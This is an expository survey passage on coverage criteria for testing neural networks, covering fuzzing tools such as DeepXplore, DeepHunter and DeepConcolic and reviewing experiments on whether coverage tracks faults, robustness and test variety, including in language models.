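DeepXplore uses a gradient to decide how to change an input. TensorFuzz and DeepHunter borrow instead from fuzzing, a method of testing ordinary software by feeding it a stream of altered inputs and watching for crashes. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, give a version for language models that shows the usual loop:

1. Take an input from a queue, which at the start holds only the seeds.
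2. Make several altered copies of it.
3. Run the model on the copies and measure coverage.
4. Save every copy that makes the model fail.
5. If a copy does not cause a failure but adds coverage, put it in the queue.

Ren and colleagues start from 1,000 seeds and stop after 10,000 copies. Step 5 separates the loop from plain random testing, because an alteration that achieves nothing by itself can become the starting point for another.

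The same step lets inputs drift away from the seed. If one mutation may change a pixel by 4 levels, a tenth-generation copy can differ from the seed by 40 levels at that pixel. Unless the tool also limits the total distance from the seed, the declared attack set grows as the loop runs, and the seed's label becomes less likely to be correct for the mutated copies.

TensorFuzz measures coverage by counting clusters of layer outputs instead of neurons. It treats a layer's outputs for each test as a point in space and starts a new cluster when the point is farther than a set distance from every existing cluster. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018) objected in *Testing Deep Neural Networks* that the maximum number of clusters is unclear, so the count cannot be converted to a percentage. DeepHunter uses metamorphic mutations, which are changes that should not alter the correct answer, and measures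 progress with several of the single-neuron criteria defined below.

DLFuzz needs only one model and keeps its changes to the input invisible. It compares the model's answers on the seed and the altered input, and its search rewards both increasing the difference between them and activating chosen neurons. This catches mistakes that several models would share, provided the model was right about the seed. But the seed's label must still apply to the altered input, so DLFuzz searches the same small neighbourhood as a standard attack.

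DeepTest, a 2017 tool for testing driving networks, shifts, rotates and blurs road photographs or adds fog and rain, and combines these changes when doing so activates more neurons. Its oracle is that the steering angle should stay roughly the same. The tool needs no gradient, so it can use weather effects that DeepXplore could not, and the resulting images lie far outside a small ball around the original photograph. The oracle is looser, though, because a car that sees the road shifted to the left may be right to steer differently, and someone has to decide how much difference to allow.

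Sekhon criticised DeepXplore and DeepTest for altering an input repeatedly until they find a suitable one. This takes time, and few of the inputs tried add coverage or expose a failure.

### Finer goals for single neurons

Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold. DeepGauge, a set of criteria from 2018, defines many targets for each neuron. A tester first runs the model on its training data and records the lowest and highest output of each neuron n, called lowₙ and highₙ. The criteria then measure where the neuron's outputs on the test set T fall relative to that range.

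K-multisection coverage divides the range into k equal sections Sₙ,₁ to Sₙ,ₖ and counts the sections that at least one test reaches:

KMNC(T) = Σₙ |{j : out(n, x) ∈ Sₙ,ⱼ for at least one x ∈ T}| / (k · |N|)

Boundary coverage looks outside the range. If U is the set of neurons that some test pushes above highₙ, and L the set that some test pushes below lowₙ, then

NBC(T) = (|U| + |L|) / (2 · |N|)

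Strong neuron activation coverage (SNAC) uses the upper side only and equals |U| / |N|. Top-k coverage compares neurons within a layer. It counts the neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer for at least one test:

TKNC(T) = |{n : n ∈ topₖ(x) for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|

Suppose a neuron's outputs ran from 0 to 10 in training, and four tests produce 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. With k = 5, the tests reach two of the five sections, so the neuron scores 40% on multisection coverage. The output of 12 crosses the upper boundary and none crosses the lower one, which gives 50% on boundary coverage and 100% on SNAC. Plain neuron coverage at a threshold of 0.75 is also 100%, and the first test alone is enough to reach it.

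The tester chooses k, and that choice largely determines the score. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the 10,000 standard MNIST test images through LeNet-1. Multisection coverage was 95% with k = 10 and 60% with k = 1,000. On LeNet-5, neuron coverage and top-k coverage stopped rising after a tenth of the images, while multisection and boundary coverage kept rising. The finer criteria can therefore still distinguish between test sets.

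Some boundary coverage goals are impossible to meet. A ReLU neuron never outputs less than zero, so if it output exactly zero for at least one training image, no test can push it below its recorded minimum. In a network made entirely of such neurons, boundary coverage cannot exceed 50%. For LeNet-5, Usman and colleagues report 0.58% for boundary coverage and 1.16% for SNAC, which counts only upper boundaries. The first figure is half the second, as it would be if no test crossed a lower boundary.

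The upper boundary of a neuron's output depends on how many inputs the tester used to find it. If N profiling inputs and s tests come from the same source, each is equally likely to produce the neuron's largest output, ignoring ties, so the chance that a test produces it is s/(s + N). With 5,000 of each, ordinary tests would cross the upper boundary of about half the neurons, and profiling fewer inputs would raise the score further.

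Published figures also depend on the software. By the definition above, raising k can never lower top-k coverage, and once k is at least the size of the largest layer, the score must be 100%. Usman and colleagues report 88.57% for LeNet-1 with k = 10 but 1.0% with k = 1,000, so their tool must be calculating a different measure under the same name.

### Goals for several neurons at once

A network's answer depends on neurons acting together, which none of these scores for single neurons captures. Sun and colleagues borrowed a remedy from aviation software, where testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In sign-sign coverage the condition is a neuron in one layer and the decision is a neuron in the next. A pair of tests x₁ and x₂ covers the pair of neurons (a, d) if

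- a switches between on and off from x₁ to x₂,
- every other neuron in a's layer stays on or stays off, and
- d switches.

The score is the share of these neuron pairs that at least one pair of tests covers. Three related criteria replace one or both switches with a change in value that the developer considers large.

Their example is a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first hidden layer computes a = 4x₁ + x₂, b = −2x₂ and c = −x₁ + x₂, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. A neuron in the next layer computes d = 2a − 7b + c.

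| Input | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 0.4, on | 0, on | −0.1, off | 0.8, on |
| (0, −1) | −1, off | 2, on | −1, off | −14, off |

(A sum of exactly zero counts as on, because ReLU leaves it unchanged.) Only a switches in the first layer, and d switches too, so the two inputs cover the pair (a, d). The rise in b from 0 to 2 turns d off, but the criterion ignores this because b is on both times. Switching off a alone would lower d from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as on. The example therefore doesn't support Sun and colleagues' interpretation of a covered pair as evidence that a independently affects d.

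Sun and colleagues found such pairs of tests using the solver-aided method behind DeepConcolic. "Concolic" combines "concrete" and "symbolic". The tool runs the network on a concrete input and records which neurons are on. While that pattern holds, each ReLU either always passes its sum through or always outputs zero, so the network reduces to additions and multiplications by fixed weights. The tool then expresses the same pattern, with one neuron switched, as linear inequalities, and a linear-programming solver finds the nearest input that satisfies them.

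In the small network, the tool would start from (0.1, 0) and look for an input that turns b on and a, c and d off. The binding constraint is 4x₁ + x₂ < 0. Lowering both inputs by δ gives 0.4 − 5δ, so the nearest solution lies just beyond δ = 0.08, at about (0.02, −0.08). The pair in the table needed a change of 1. If the solver finds no solution, no input has that exact pattern, which a failed gradient search can't prove. But the result covers only that pattern, and an input with a different one may still fool the model.

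The number of patterns is the main obstacle to covering them all. LeNet-1 has 52 neurons by Pei and colleagues' count, so it has up to 2⁵² on/off patterns, or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵. Testing one image for each pattern would take 143 years at a million images a second. Many of the patterns cannot occur, since all the neurons respond to the same image, but testers have no list of the ones that can. The neuron count also depends on the convention used. Usman and colleagues' percentages for LeNet-1 fit a count of 42, which would divide the number of patterns by 1,024.

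DeepCT, a method from combinatorial testing, offers a compromise between the two extremes. It takes every set of t neurons within a layer and asks for all 2ᵗ on/off combinations of that set. In a layer of n neurons this makes 2ᵗ · C(n, t) goals, where C(n, t) is the number of ways to choose t neurons from n. If LeNet-1's 52 neurons all stood in one layer, the goals would grow like this:

| Neurons taken together (t) | Sets | Goals |
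|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 104 |
| 2 | 1,326 | 5,304 |
| 3 | 22,100 | 176,800 |
| 5 | 2,598,960 | 83,166,720 |
| 52 | 1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Each test meets one goal in every set, so more goals do not always require many more tests. If a tester could switch the neurons on and off freely, nine tests would meet all 5,304 goals for pairs. At t = 52 there is only one set, so every goal needs its own test.

In real networks, neurons do not switch on and off independently. Sekhon's measure takes triplets of neurons, two in one layer and one in the next, and requires tests to produce every on/off combination of each pair within the triplet. Ten random images covered 8.9% of these combinations on average across LeNet-1, LeNet-4 and LeNet-5, compared with 30.5% for neuron coverage. After 550 guided tests, the figures were 31% and 98.5%. In LeNet-1, the most common pattern was every neuron on, which covers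 the same combinations each time.

Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan, Pang and Wang introduced in 2023, drops on and off altogether. It measures how widely the outputs of each layer spread out over the test set. For one neuron the spread is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. For two neurons, the covariance measures whether they rise and fall together:

cov(i, j) = E[(oᵢ − E[oᵢ]) · (oⱼ − E[oⱼ])]

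Here oᵢ is the output of neuron i, and E is the average over the tests. A layer l with mₗ neurons has mₗ² such numbers, counting each neuron's variance as its covariance with itself. NLC averages their absolute values and adds up the layers:

NLC = Σₗ (1/mₗ²) · Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(i, j)|

### Memory and computing time

Every criterion requires running the model once per test. Ren and colleagues calculated how much computation the bookkeeping adds, and used this to choose which criteria to try on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. In the table, m is the number of neurons in the whole network and n is the number in one layer.

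| Criterion | How the work grows | Used on transformers? |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron, boundary, SNAC | With m, for each test | Yes |
| K-multisection | With k · m, for each test | Yes |
| Top-k | With n log n per layer, for each test | No |
| NLC | With n² per layer, for each test | Yes |
| Causality-aware | With n² per layer, in three layers only | Yes |
| Sign-sign | With m², for each pair of tests | No |
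| Combinations of t neurons | With t · C(n, t) per layer, for each test | No |
| Paths through k layers | With the product of k layer widths, for each test | No |

Causality-aware coverage uses the tests to estimate which connections between neurons carry a real influence, and measures the share it could confirm. A path criterion requires every on/off combination along each chain of neurons from layer to layer. Ren and colleagues also left out two criteria that trace which neurons mattered most for each answer, because the tracing requires more access to the model and suits classifiers better than models that write text.

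LLaMA-7B, the largest model in the study, has 32 blocks, and Ren and colleagues count four sets of outputs in each block as neurons. Three of the sets have 4,096 outputs each and the fourth has 11,008, which makes 745,472 neurons across all the blocks. Neuron coverage needs one yes-or-no entry per neuron, which takes less than 1 MB even at one byte per entry. Multisection coverage with k = 100 needs about 75 MB.

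NLC needs a covariance matrix for every set. For a layer 11,008 wide, the matrix has 11,008² entries, about 121 million, which occupy 485 MB at 4 bytes each. Over 32 blocks that is 15.5 GB. The narrower sets add 6.4 GB, for a total of about 22 GB, compared with roughly 14 GB for the model's own weights at 2 bytes each. Because each matrix is symmetric, storing only half of it would halve the total, but doubling the width of the model would quadruple the total.

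NLC's arithmetic is less of a burden than its memory use. Updating the matrices takes about 2.7 billion multiplications per test. Running a model with 7 billion weights takes roughly 7 billion multiplications for each token (a word or part of a word), or 175 billion for a sentence of 25 tokens, so NLC adds less than 2% to the calculations.

Sign-sign coverage is impractical at this size. With 5,000 tests and 745,472 neurons, Ren and colleagues' formula gives about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ steps, which would take five months at a trillion steps a second. Sun and colleagues used fully connected networks of a few hundred neurons to recognise digits, and each call to the solver took between 0.49 and 0.94 seconds on a laptop. One of those networks has hidden layers of 87, 33 and 62 neurons, which gives 4,917 pairs of neurons between neighbouring hidden layers. Calling the solver once for each pair would take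 about 48 minutes in total. To save time, they also tried keeping only the ten strongest connections into each neuron, with similar results. On VGG-16, they replaced the solver with a gradient search and sampled 2,000 pairs of neuron groups.

The other exclusions are easier to dispute. Ren and colleagues say that the resources needed to cover combinations of neurons grow exponentially, but the growth is in t, the number of neurons in each combination, and a tester can keep t small. Pairs of neurons in a layer 11,008 wide give 242 million coverage goals, which fit into 30 MB at one bit each, a sixteenth of the memory that NLC uses for the same layer. Triplets need 222 GB, so the objection holds from t = 3 upwards. Top-k coverage is even less demanding, since sorting a layer of this width takes a few hundred times fewer steps than updating the covariance matrix that NLC uses. The memory use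 in Ren and colleagues' table is that of a related criterion, which stores every distinct combination of top neurons.

Measured times do not follow the formulas closely either. Ren and colleagues ran their mutation loop with the three criteria that require the least computation. Producing 10,000 altered texts for classification took about 97 seconds with neuron coverage, 115 with boundary coverage and 157 with SNAC, even though SNAC checks one boundary per neuron and boundary coverage checks two. Using all three together took 265 seconds. For translation and summarization, the times rose to between 36 minutes and just over two hours because the models were larger and the outputs longer. Even in a small network, tracking coverage can take longer than generating tests. LeNet-5 has 651,720 of Sekhon's triplets, and each update took 2.08 seconds, while DeepXplore needs less than a second to generate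 a test.

### Labels and valid inputs

Having people judge the altered inputs often takes longer than running the tests. At ten seconds each, 10,000 inputs take a person 28 hours, while the longest of Ren and colleagues' classification runs took less than five minutes. Most tools therefore use a substitute for human judgement. Sun and colleagues reuse the label of a nearby known input, which they acknowledge is a compromise forced by the cost of asking people. DeepXplore compares several models, which still leaves some checking to do. Sekhon found that it passed some wrong answers and reported some correct ones as failures.

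Checking that a test input makes sense is separate from checking the model's answer. An autoencoder like Dola and colleagues' can check images, but someone has to train one for each kind of data. Text is harder to check because a small edit can reverse its meaning. Ren and colleagues ruled out swapping the positions of words because it can change what a sentence means, as when "man" and "telescope" trade places in "I saw a man with a telescope". They used synonyms, changes of tense and repetition instead. These edits are less likely to change the meaning, but they still can, particularly in a loop that mutates its own earlier output. After several rounds of synonym replacement, a sentence may need a different label, and the loop would then record the model's correct answer as a failure.

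Many projects therefore label only part of what they generate. In their survey, Guo and colleagues describe methods that have people label the inputs that add the most coverage first. This saves money only to the extent that added coverage helps identify inputs the model gets wrong.

### Deciding when to stop

A coverage-guided search usually ends when it reaches a target or runs out of computing time. Stopping at a target requires a score with a known maximum, and NLC has none. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that NLC does not qualify as a coverage criterion, partly for this reason.

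They also object that the score can fall when a tester adds tests. For example, if two tests produce outputs of +10 and −10 from one neuron, the mean is 0 and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to (100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5, so the larger test set scores lower even though it includes both original tests.

This is the normal case. A new output lowers the variance of n earlier ones whenever it lies closer to their mean than σ√((n + 1)/n), where σ is their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. (Ren and colleagues print the fraction upside down, which matters only when n is small.) With many tests, this limit is close to one standard deviation. If a neuron's outputs follow a bell curve, about two thirds of new tests drawn from the same source will reduce that neuron's contribution to NLC.

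Yuan and colleagues knew of the problem and proposed updating the score only when a test raises it. This stops the score from falling but makes it depend on the order of the tests. If +10 and −10 come first, the neuron's score ends at 100 and the other two tests don't change it. If +5 and −5 come first, it rises from 25 to 62.5. Kim and colleagues shuffled standard image test sets twenty times for each of three networks. NLC differed between the best and worst orders by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images, and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. A developer comparing two test sets on ImageNet could not trust a difference of a few per cent.

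There is still a serious case for a continuous measure. Kim and colleagues report that Yuan and colleagues set out eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it should describe a neuron's output precisely, account for correlations between neurons, update quickly and leave no settings for the user to choose. A threshold of 0.75 treats outputs of 0.74 and 0.76 as different and outputs of 0.76 and 9 as the same, for no reason connected with the network. Kim and colleagues accept this criticism of thresholds. Yuan and colleagues answered the objection that NLC has no maximum by saying that coverage of a neural network is not comparable with coverage of ordinary software. They said developers should push the score as high as they can. That is reasonable advice for a program that generates tests, but it gives no point at which to stop. Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could be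 useful for generating tests, apart from its tendency to fall.

They prefer to divide a continuous scale into a fixed number of regions and count those that the tests reach. Two of them, Kim and Yoo, had earlier built a criterion called surprise coverage this way. Using regions ensures that the score never falls, that order does not matter and that a maximum exists. However, that maximum is only as meaningful as the division. On the same 10,000 images, LeNet-1 scores 95% when the number of regions is set to 10 and 60% when it is set to 1,000.

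Kim and colleagues found two further faults in how NLC condenses a matrix into one number. Adding up absolute values discards the matrix's structure, so two layers with quite different correlations can get the same score. NLC also adds the layers together, so those with large outputs dominate the total. In the image networks they tested, the last layer supplied more than 89% of it. If the same were true of LLaMA-7B, nearly all of the 22 GB would go to layers that hardly affect the result.

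They suggest replacing the sum with the determinant of the covariance matrix, which measures the volume that the outputs fill, but mention that it takes longer to compute. A more basic problem is that the determinant is exactly zero whenever the number of tests is no larger than the width of the layer. For a layer 11,008 wide, the score would stay at zero through the first 11,008 tests, more than twice as many as Ren and colleagues used in their test sets.

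Without a meaningful coverage target, the budget determines how long testing runs. Research on ordinary software gives an idea of how much a larger budget helps. In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied campaigns on almost three hundred open-source programs and found that twice as many machines rediscover the known bugs in about half the time. Finding linearly more new bugs in the same time, however, takes exponentially more machines. For example, if one kind of failure turns up in every 10 trials on average, the next in every 100 and the next in every 1,000, each additional discovery takes ten times as many trials as the one before. Finding the sixth takes about a million trials, nearly all of which repeat earlier results.

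This is an analogy, since Böhme and Falk did not test neural networks. It fits mutation loops best, because they also alter inputs at random and keep what is new. A gradient search can reach in a few steps a failure that random trials would almost never find, so the effort it takes need not grow in the same way. But it most readily finds the failures nearest the seed. For rotations, fog or reworded sentences, testers often have no useful gradient and must use trial and error. A long stretch without new discoveries may then only mean that the next one is ten times rarer.

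## Controlled experiments on whether coverage reveals faults

Tests with high coverage might find more faults, the model that passes them might be more robust, or the tests might be more varied. A coverage criterion can provide one of these benefits without the others, although papers that propose such criteria tend to treat the three as a single benefit. In experiments since 2019, the results have differed for each.

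Most of these experiments count each input that the model gets wrong as a fault. In *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective*, Ming Yan, Chen and colleagues (2020) acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers checked whether two failing inputs came from the same underlying mistake, because checking takes too much manual work. A method can therefore be credited with finding more faults when it exposes one weakness many times.

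### Failing inputs and coverage scores

Early support for the finer criteria came from researchers who found that a test set's coverage rose when they added an equal number of adversarial inputs. Ming Yan and colleagues suspected that any new inputs would raise coverage, and tested this on LeNet-5 with multisection coverage. A set of 5,000 MNIST test images scored 61.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial images raised the score to 65.87%, but adding 5,000 more ordinary test images raised it to 68.77%.

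They therefore fixed the number of tests. For each of ten pairs of model and dataset, drawn from images, driving, speech and text, they sampled 500 test sets of 800 inputs, with the share of failing inputs varying between zero and 70%. They then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between coverage and that share. The correlation is 1 if sorting the 500 sets by either measure gives the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

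Neuron coverage correlated poorly with the share of failures in a test set, with correlations from −0.64 to 0.40 across six image classifiers and four attacks. Multisection coverage did worse, with correlations as low as −0.98. As the share of failures grew, the neurons' outputs concentrated in the sections near the ends of their range, so the test set as a whole reached fewer sections.

The results for boundary coverage depended on the attack. The correlations were between 0.47 and 0.80 when the failing inputs came from the fast gradient sign method, but all were slightly negative when the inputs came from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The fast method moves every pixel by a full step, while Carlini and Wagner's searches for the smallest change that causes a failure. Images from the fast method therefore lie farther from ordinary ones and push more neurons outside their recorded range. A criterion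 that responds to the size of a change can thus appear to detect faults when the attack makes large changes.

Surprise coverage did much better. It measures how much a network's internal activity on a test input differs from its activity on the training data, divides the range of possible differences into sections, and counts how many the tests reach. One version, based on likelihood, had correlations of at least 0.94 on three of the six classifiers, but only 0.18 to 0.58 on VGG-16. Another, based on distance, did well on VGG-16 but had negative correlations on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The tester also has to set an upper limit on surprise to exclude irrelevant inputs. When Ming Yan's group lowered this limit on one network to exclude the most surprising 2% to 10% of inputs, the correlation fell steadily.

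Even the high figures may not show that surprise coverage detects faults. In these test sets, all the passing inputs were ordinary, while many of the failing inputs had been altered by an attack. A criterion that responded to the alteration but was unrelated to the model's errors could score just as well.

Ren and colleagues included the missing control in their experiments on language models, though they did not test surprise coverage. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 altered copies that made the model fail or 5,000 that left its answer unchanged. In their example, the model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Misspelling "How" as "Htow" doesn't change its answer, but misspelling "medicine" as "medicwne" does. If coverage responds to errors, the copies that cause failures should increase it clearly more than the harmless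 ones.

The table gives the average gains, in percentage points, for decoder-only models, the type that includes LLaMA and GPT-2.

| Criterion | Gain from harmless copies | Gain from failing copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage, threshold 0.75 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| Multisection, k = 100 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Boundary | 21.6 | 22.1 |
| Causality-aware | 0.1 | 0.6 |

About 95% of the 22-point rise in boundary coverage would have occurred with harmless misspellings alone, so the rise is not strong evidence that the criterion detects adversarial inputs. Ren and colleagues give the average advantage of misspelled copies that caused errors over harmless ones as 0.32% in their abstract and 0.28% in their results, while the entries in their table average 0.23 percentage points. The 95% estimate holds whichever figure is right.

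The remaining advantage is probably real for several criteria. It was statistically significant in 16 of the 26 comparisons that could be tested, and neuron coverage at the high threshold rose about twice as much for failing copies in decoder-only models. But an attack keeps editing a text until the model's answer changes, so the failing copies may contain heavier edits.

### Searching with coverage as a guide

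Li and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argued that coverage-guided tools had found faults because they were searching for adversarial inputs, and that coverage itself contributed little to the search. Their preliminary study used two datasets. According to Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, the study found adversarial inputs throughout the space that coverage criteria divide up, which would mean that a search can find failures without reaching new regions.

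Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the matter by adding coverage to attacks that already worked. One was Carlini and Wagner's. The other was projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and pulls the image back into the permitted ball after each. With the addition, Carlini and Wagner's attack looks for the change δ that minimises

c · L(F(x + δ), y) + ‖δ‖∞ + λ · Σₗ KL(outₗ(x + δ), U)

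L is low when the model F no longer gives the label y, c sets the weight of that goal, and the second term keeps the change small. The last term, which is new, measures how far the neurons' outputs in each layer l are from a uniform distribution U. A larger λ spreads activity more evenly across each layer, which activates more neurons.

The term did raise coverage. With the threshold at 0.2, neuron coverage was on average 17% higher, in relative terms, than on the original images. But the attacks succeeded less often as λ grew:

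| λ | 0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 65% | 53% | 51% | 48% | 43% | 38% | 35% |

The researchers generated 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight models, six that classify images and two that steer a car. They compared neuron coverage with attack success at four thresholds for each model and attack, making 64 comparisons. Only two showed a strong positive correlation (above 0.7), and 33 showed a negative one. For eight, the correlation could not be calculated.

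The count of two slightly understates how well coverage did, because the threshold is high. On ResNet56, five of the eight correlations lay between 0.5 and 0.6. The table of success rates also has a weakness. An attack that must satisfy a second goal has less freedom to pursue the first, so a penalty on something irrelevant might also have lowered the success rate. The experiment is good evidence against making coverage a goal of an attack, but weaker evidence that high coverage in itself goes with fewer failures.

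*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan et al., 2020) compared DeepHunter, a coverage-guided mutation tool, with plain PGD on eight image classifiers. Each method generated 1,000 images per model. PGD fooled seven of the models on at least 99.8% of its images and the eighth, VGG-16, on 88.7%. DeepHunter's rates ranged from 61.7% to 94.4%, with the highest on VGG-16, the only model where it beat PGD. PGD also needed much smaller changes. On MNIST, its largest change to any pixel was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with an average of more than 0.96 for DeepHunter, which rotates and shifts images.

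*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with an added dataset of satellite images, a larger network and a second gradient method. The gradient methods again caused significantly more errors (p < 0.001, so chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand trials). Yang's group also tested whether rotations and blurs explained DeepHunter's weaker results. A version limited to those changes did about as well as one limited to brightness, contrast, noise and changed pixels.

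Neither comparison isolates the effect of coverage, since DeepHunter mutates images at random and PGD follows a gradient. Shenao Yan and colleagues came closer in another experiment, where they adapted the gradient attack to limit any change in coverage while it looked for errors. It still succeeded almost every time, on every model and dataset. An attacker can therefore find failures that add little to the coverage score, and a tool that keeps only inputs with new coverage could discard them.

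Ren and colleagues obtained the most favourable result for guided search. They ran their mutation loop on text classifiers with and without coverage guidance, producing 10,000 altered texts in each run.

| Guidance | Failing texts | Gain over no guidance, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,589 | – |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 | 0.15 |
| Boundary coverage | 1,815 | 2.26 |
| Strong neuron activation | 1,801 | 2.12 |
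| All three | 2,045 | 4.56 |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement as 4.56%, which is correct as a difference in percentage points. The combined criteria found 29% more failures than the unguided run. The introduction gives the improvement as 3.35%, which does not match any figure in the paper's tables. On translation and summarization, the combined criteria lowered the BLEU score by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for unguided mutation. BLEU measures how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text.

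This gain may not come from coverage. Ren and colleagues describe a baseline that mutates the original texts, while the guided loop also puts altered copies back in the queue and alters them again. Repeatedly altered copies carry more edits, which cause more errors, including false alarms where the correct label has changed. A criterion that is easy to increase keeps more copies in the queue. This could explain both the small gain from neuron coverage, which is often nearly complete at the start and so hard to increase, and the larger gain from using three criteria together. A baseline that put randomly chosen copies back at the same rate would show whether coverage contributes to the gain.

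The run with all three criteria took 2.7 times as long as the run with neuron coverage alone. At a constant rate, the search using neuron coverage alone would find about 4,400 failing texts in the time the combined search takes to find 2,045. Ren and colleagues don't report a time for the unguided run, which has less to compute than any of the others.

### Coverage and the robustness of the model

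A developer might use coverage to judge the model itself, reasoning that a network whose tests reached most of its neurons has fewer undiscovered faults. Dong and colleagues trained 25 image classifiers from four families of networks. They attacked each classifier with three methods and retrained it separately on the results of each attack, for a total of 100 models. The study took more than 6,100 GPU hours.

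Their main measure of robustness was the CLEVER score, which estimates a distance from the seed within which no adversarial input exists. It is a statistical estimate and not a certificate. They compared it with coverage by Kendall's rank correlation, which takes every pair of models and checks whether the one with higher coverage also has the higher score. If C pairs agree and D pairs disagree, and there are no ties,

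τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Neuron coverage's significant correlations with the robustness score were between −0.16 and −0.29. At −0.29, the model with higher coverage is less robust in about 65% of pairs. Among the other criteria, only strong neuron activation coverage correlated positively with the score, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage had no significant relation to the other robustness measure, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly a network's output can change with its input.

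Dong's group measured every model's coverage with the same standard test images, so coverage differed between models because the networks differed. Networks in which ordinary images activated more neurons were slightly less robust on average. These figures therefore do not show that better testing makes a model worse, and they cannot be used to judge whether one set of tests is more thorough than another.

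Dong and colleagues also ran a retraining experiment, which bears more directly on testing. They measured how much adding adversarial inputs to the tests raised coverage, and compared this with how much retraining on such inputs changed robustness. They found no correlation, except a negative one between top-k coverage and the CLEVER score on CIFAR-10. They suggest that while fixing a bug in ordinary software leaves the rest of the program as it was, retraining adjusts the whole network, so the result may behave like a new model with new weaknesses.

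Working with one model at a time, Shenao Yan and colleagues added adversarial images to the training data in ten steps of 250. At each step they chose the images that raised coverage most, then retrained the model. Coverage rose throughout, but none of the eleven quality measures, which included the error rate under attack and the size of the change an attack needed, improved steadily. Across all the models, the correlations between coverage criteria and quality measures stayed between −0.4 and 0.4.

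Yang and colleagues found the same pattern and then tested the effect of coverage separately from that of failure. They generated altered images, kept those that the model misclassified, and divided them into images that added coverage and images that did not. They then retrained one copy of the model on each group. If failures that add coverage are more useful for training, the first copy should perform better. The difference was not significant on any of the eleven quality measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. A test of this kind can miss a small effect, and two of the measures came fairly close to the usual cut-off of 0.05. Still, the result gives developers no reason to measure coverage when choosing failures to train on.

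A model's gains from retraining depend largely on the kind of alteration it was trained on. The table shows Shenao Yan's results for one network that reads house numbers in street photographs.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary images | On coverage-guided images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.7% | 76.1% | 0% |
| Plus coverage-guided images | 94.0% | 83.0% | 0% |
| Plus PGD images | 85.8% | 71.3% | 46.6% |

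Training on coverage-guided images improved accuracy on other coverage-guided images but gave no protection against PGD. Training on PGD images helped against PGD but lost some accuracy on the coverage-guided images. A developer would therefore have learned almost nothing about how a model would do on one test from a good result on the other.

Shenao Yan's group attributed this to DeepHunter's use of rotations and blurs, which gradient attacks cannot produce. Yang and colleagues tested that explanation by limiting DeepHunter to changes in brightness, contrast, noise and individual pixels. Training on gradient attacks still did not fix the failures DeepHunter found. The size of the changes may matter more than their type, since a large shift in brightness also falls far outside the small ball that PGD searches.

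### Coverage and variety

Coverage works best as a measure of how varied a test set is. DeepXplore's own experiment judged variety only by the distance between tests and their seeds. Ming Yan and colleagues used a more useful definition, the number of classes in a test set. They increased that number in ten steps while keeping each set at 800 inputs, half of them failures. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage rose with the number of classes on all six image classifiers.

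They also repeated their experiment on failing inputs with test sets drawn from only a tenth of the classes, which is one class for a ten-class dataset. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the six classifiers and four attacks.

| Criterion | With failures, all classes present | With failures, a tenth of the classes | With number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron | −0.64 to 0.40 | 0.38 to 0.96 | 0.65 to 1.00 |
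| Top-k | −0.50 to 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.99 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| Multisection | −0.98 to 0.15 | −0.85 to 0.99 | 0.01 to 0.99 |
| Boundary | −0.34 to 0.80 | −0.60 to 0.87 | −0.94 to 0.81 |
| Surprise (likelihood) | 0.18 to 0.98 | −0.04 to 0.99 | −0.83 to 0.25 |

In the middle column, coverage rises with failures only because a failure makes the test set more varied in which neurons it activates. Suppose every image in a test set shows a cat. The images that the model classifies correctly activate the neurons it uses for cats. An image that it mistakes for a truck also activates some of the neurons it uses for trucks, so the failure raises coverage. If the test set also contained real trucks, those neurons would already be covered and the mistake would add no coverage.

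The values near 1 in the last column make the relation look tighter than it is. Ming Yan's group correlated only the median coverage at each of the ten levels of variety, which hides the scatter among test sets at the same level. A correlation of 0.99 therefore means that typical coverage rises with the number of classes, but a tester can't infer the variety of a single test set from its score that precisely.

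Ren and colleagues found a similar relation in language models. They compared three sets: 5,000 different texts, 5,000 texts made by altering a small sample of those many times, and a larger set made the same way. A criterion passed if it ranked the different texts first, the larger repetitive set second and the smaller one last. This happened in 26 of 33 cases for classification and 18 of 22 for translation and summarization, or 44 of 55 in total (the paper prints 56).

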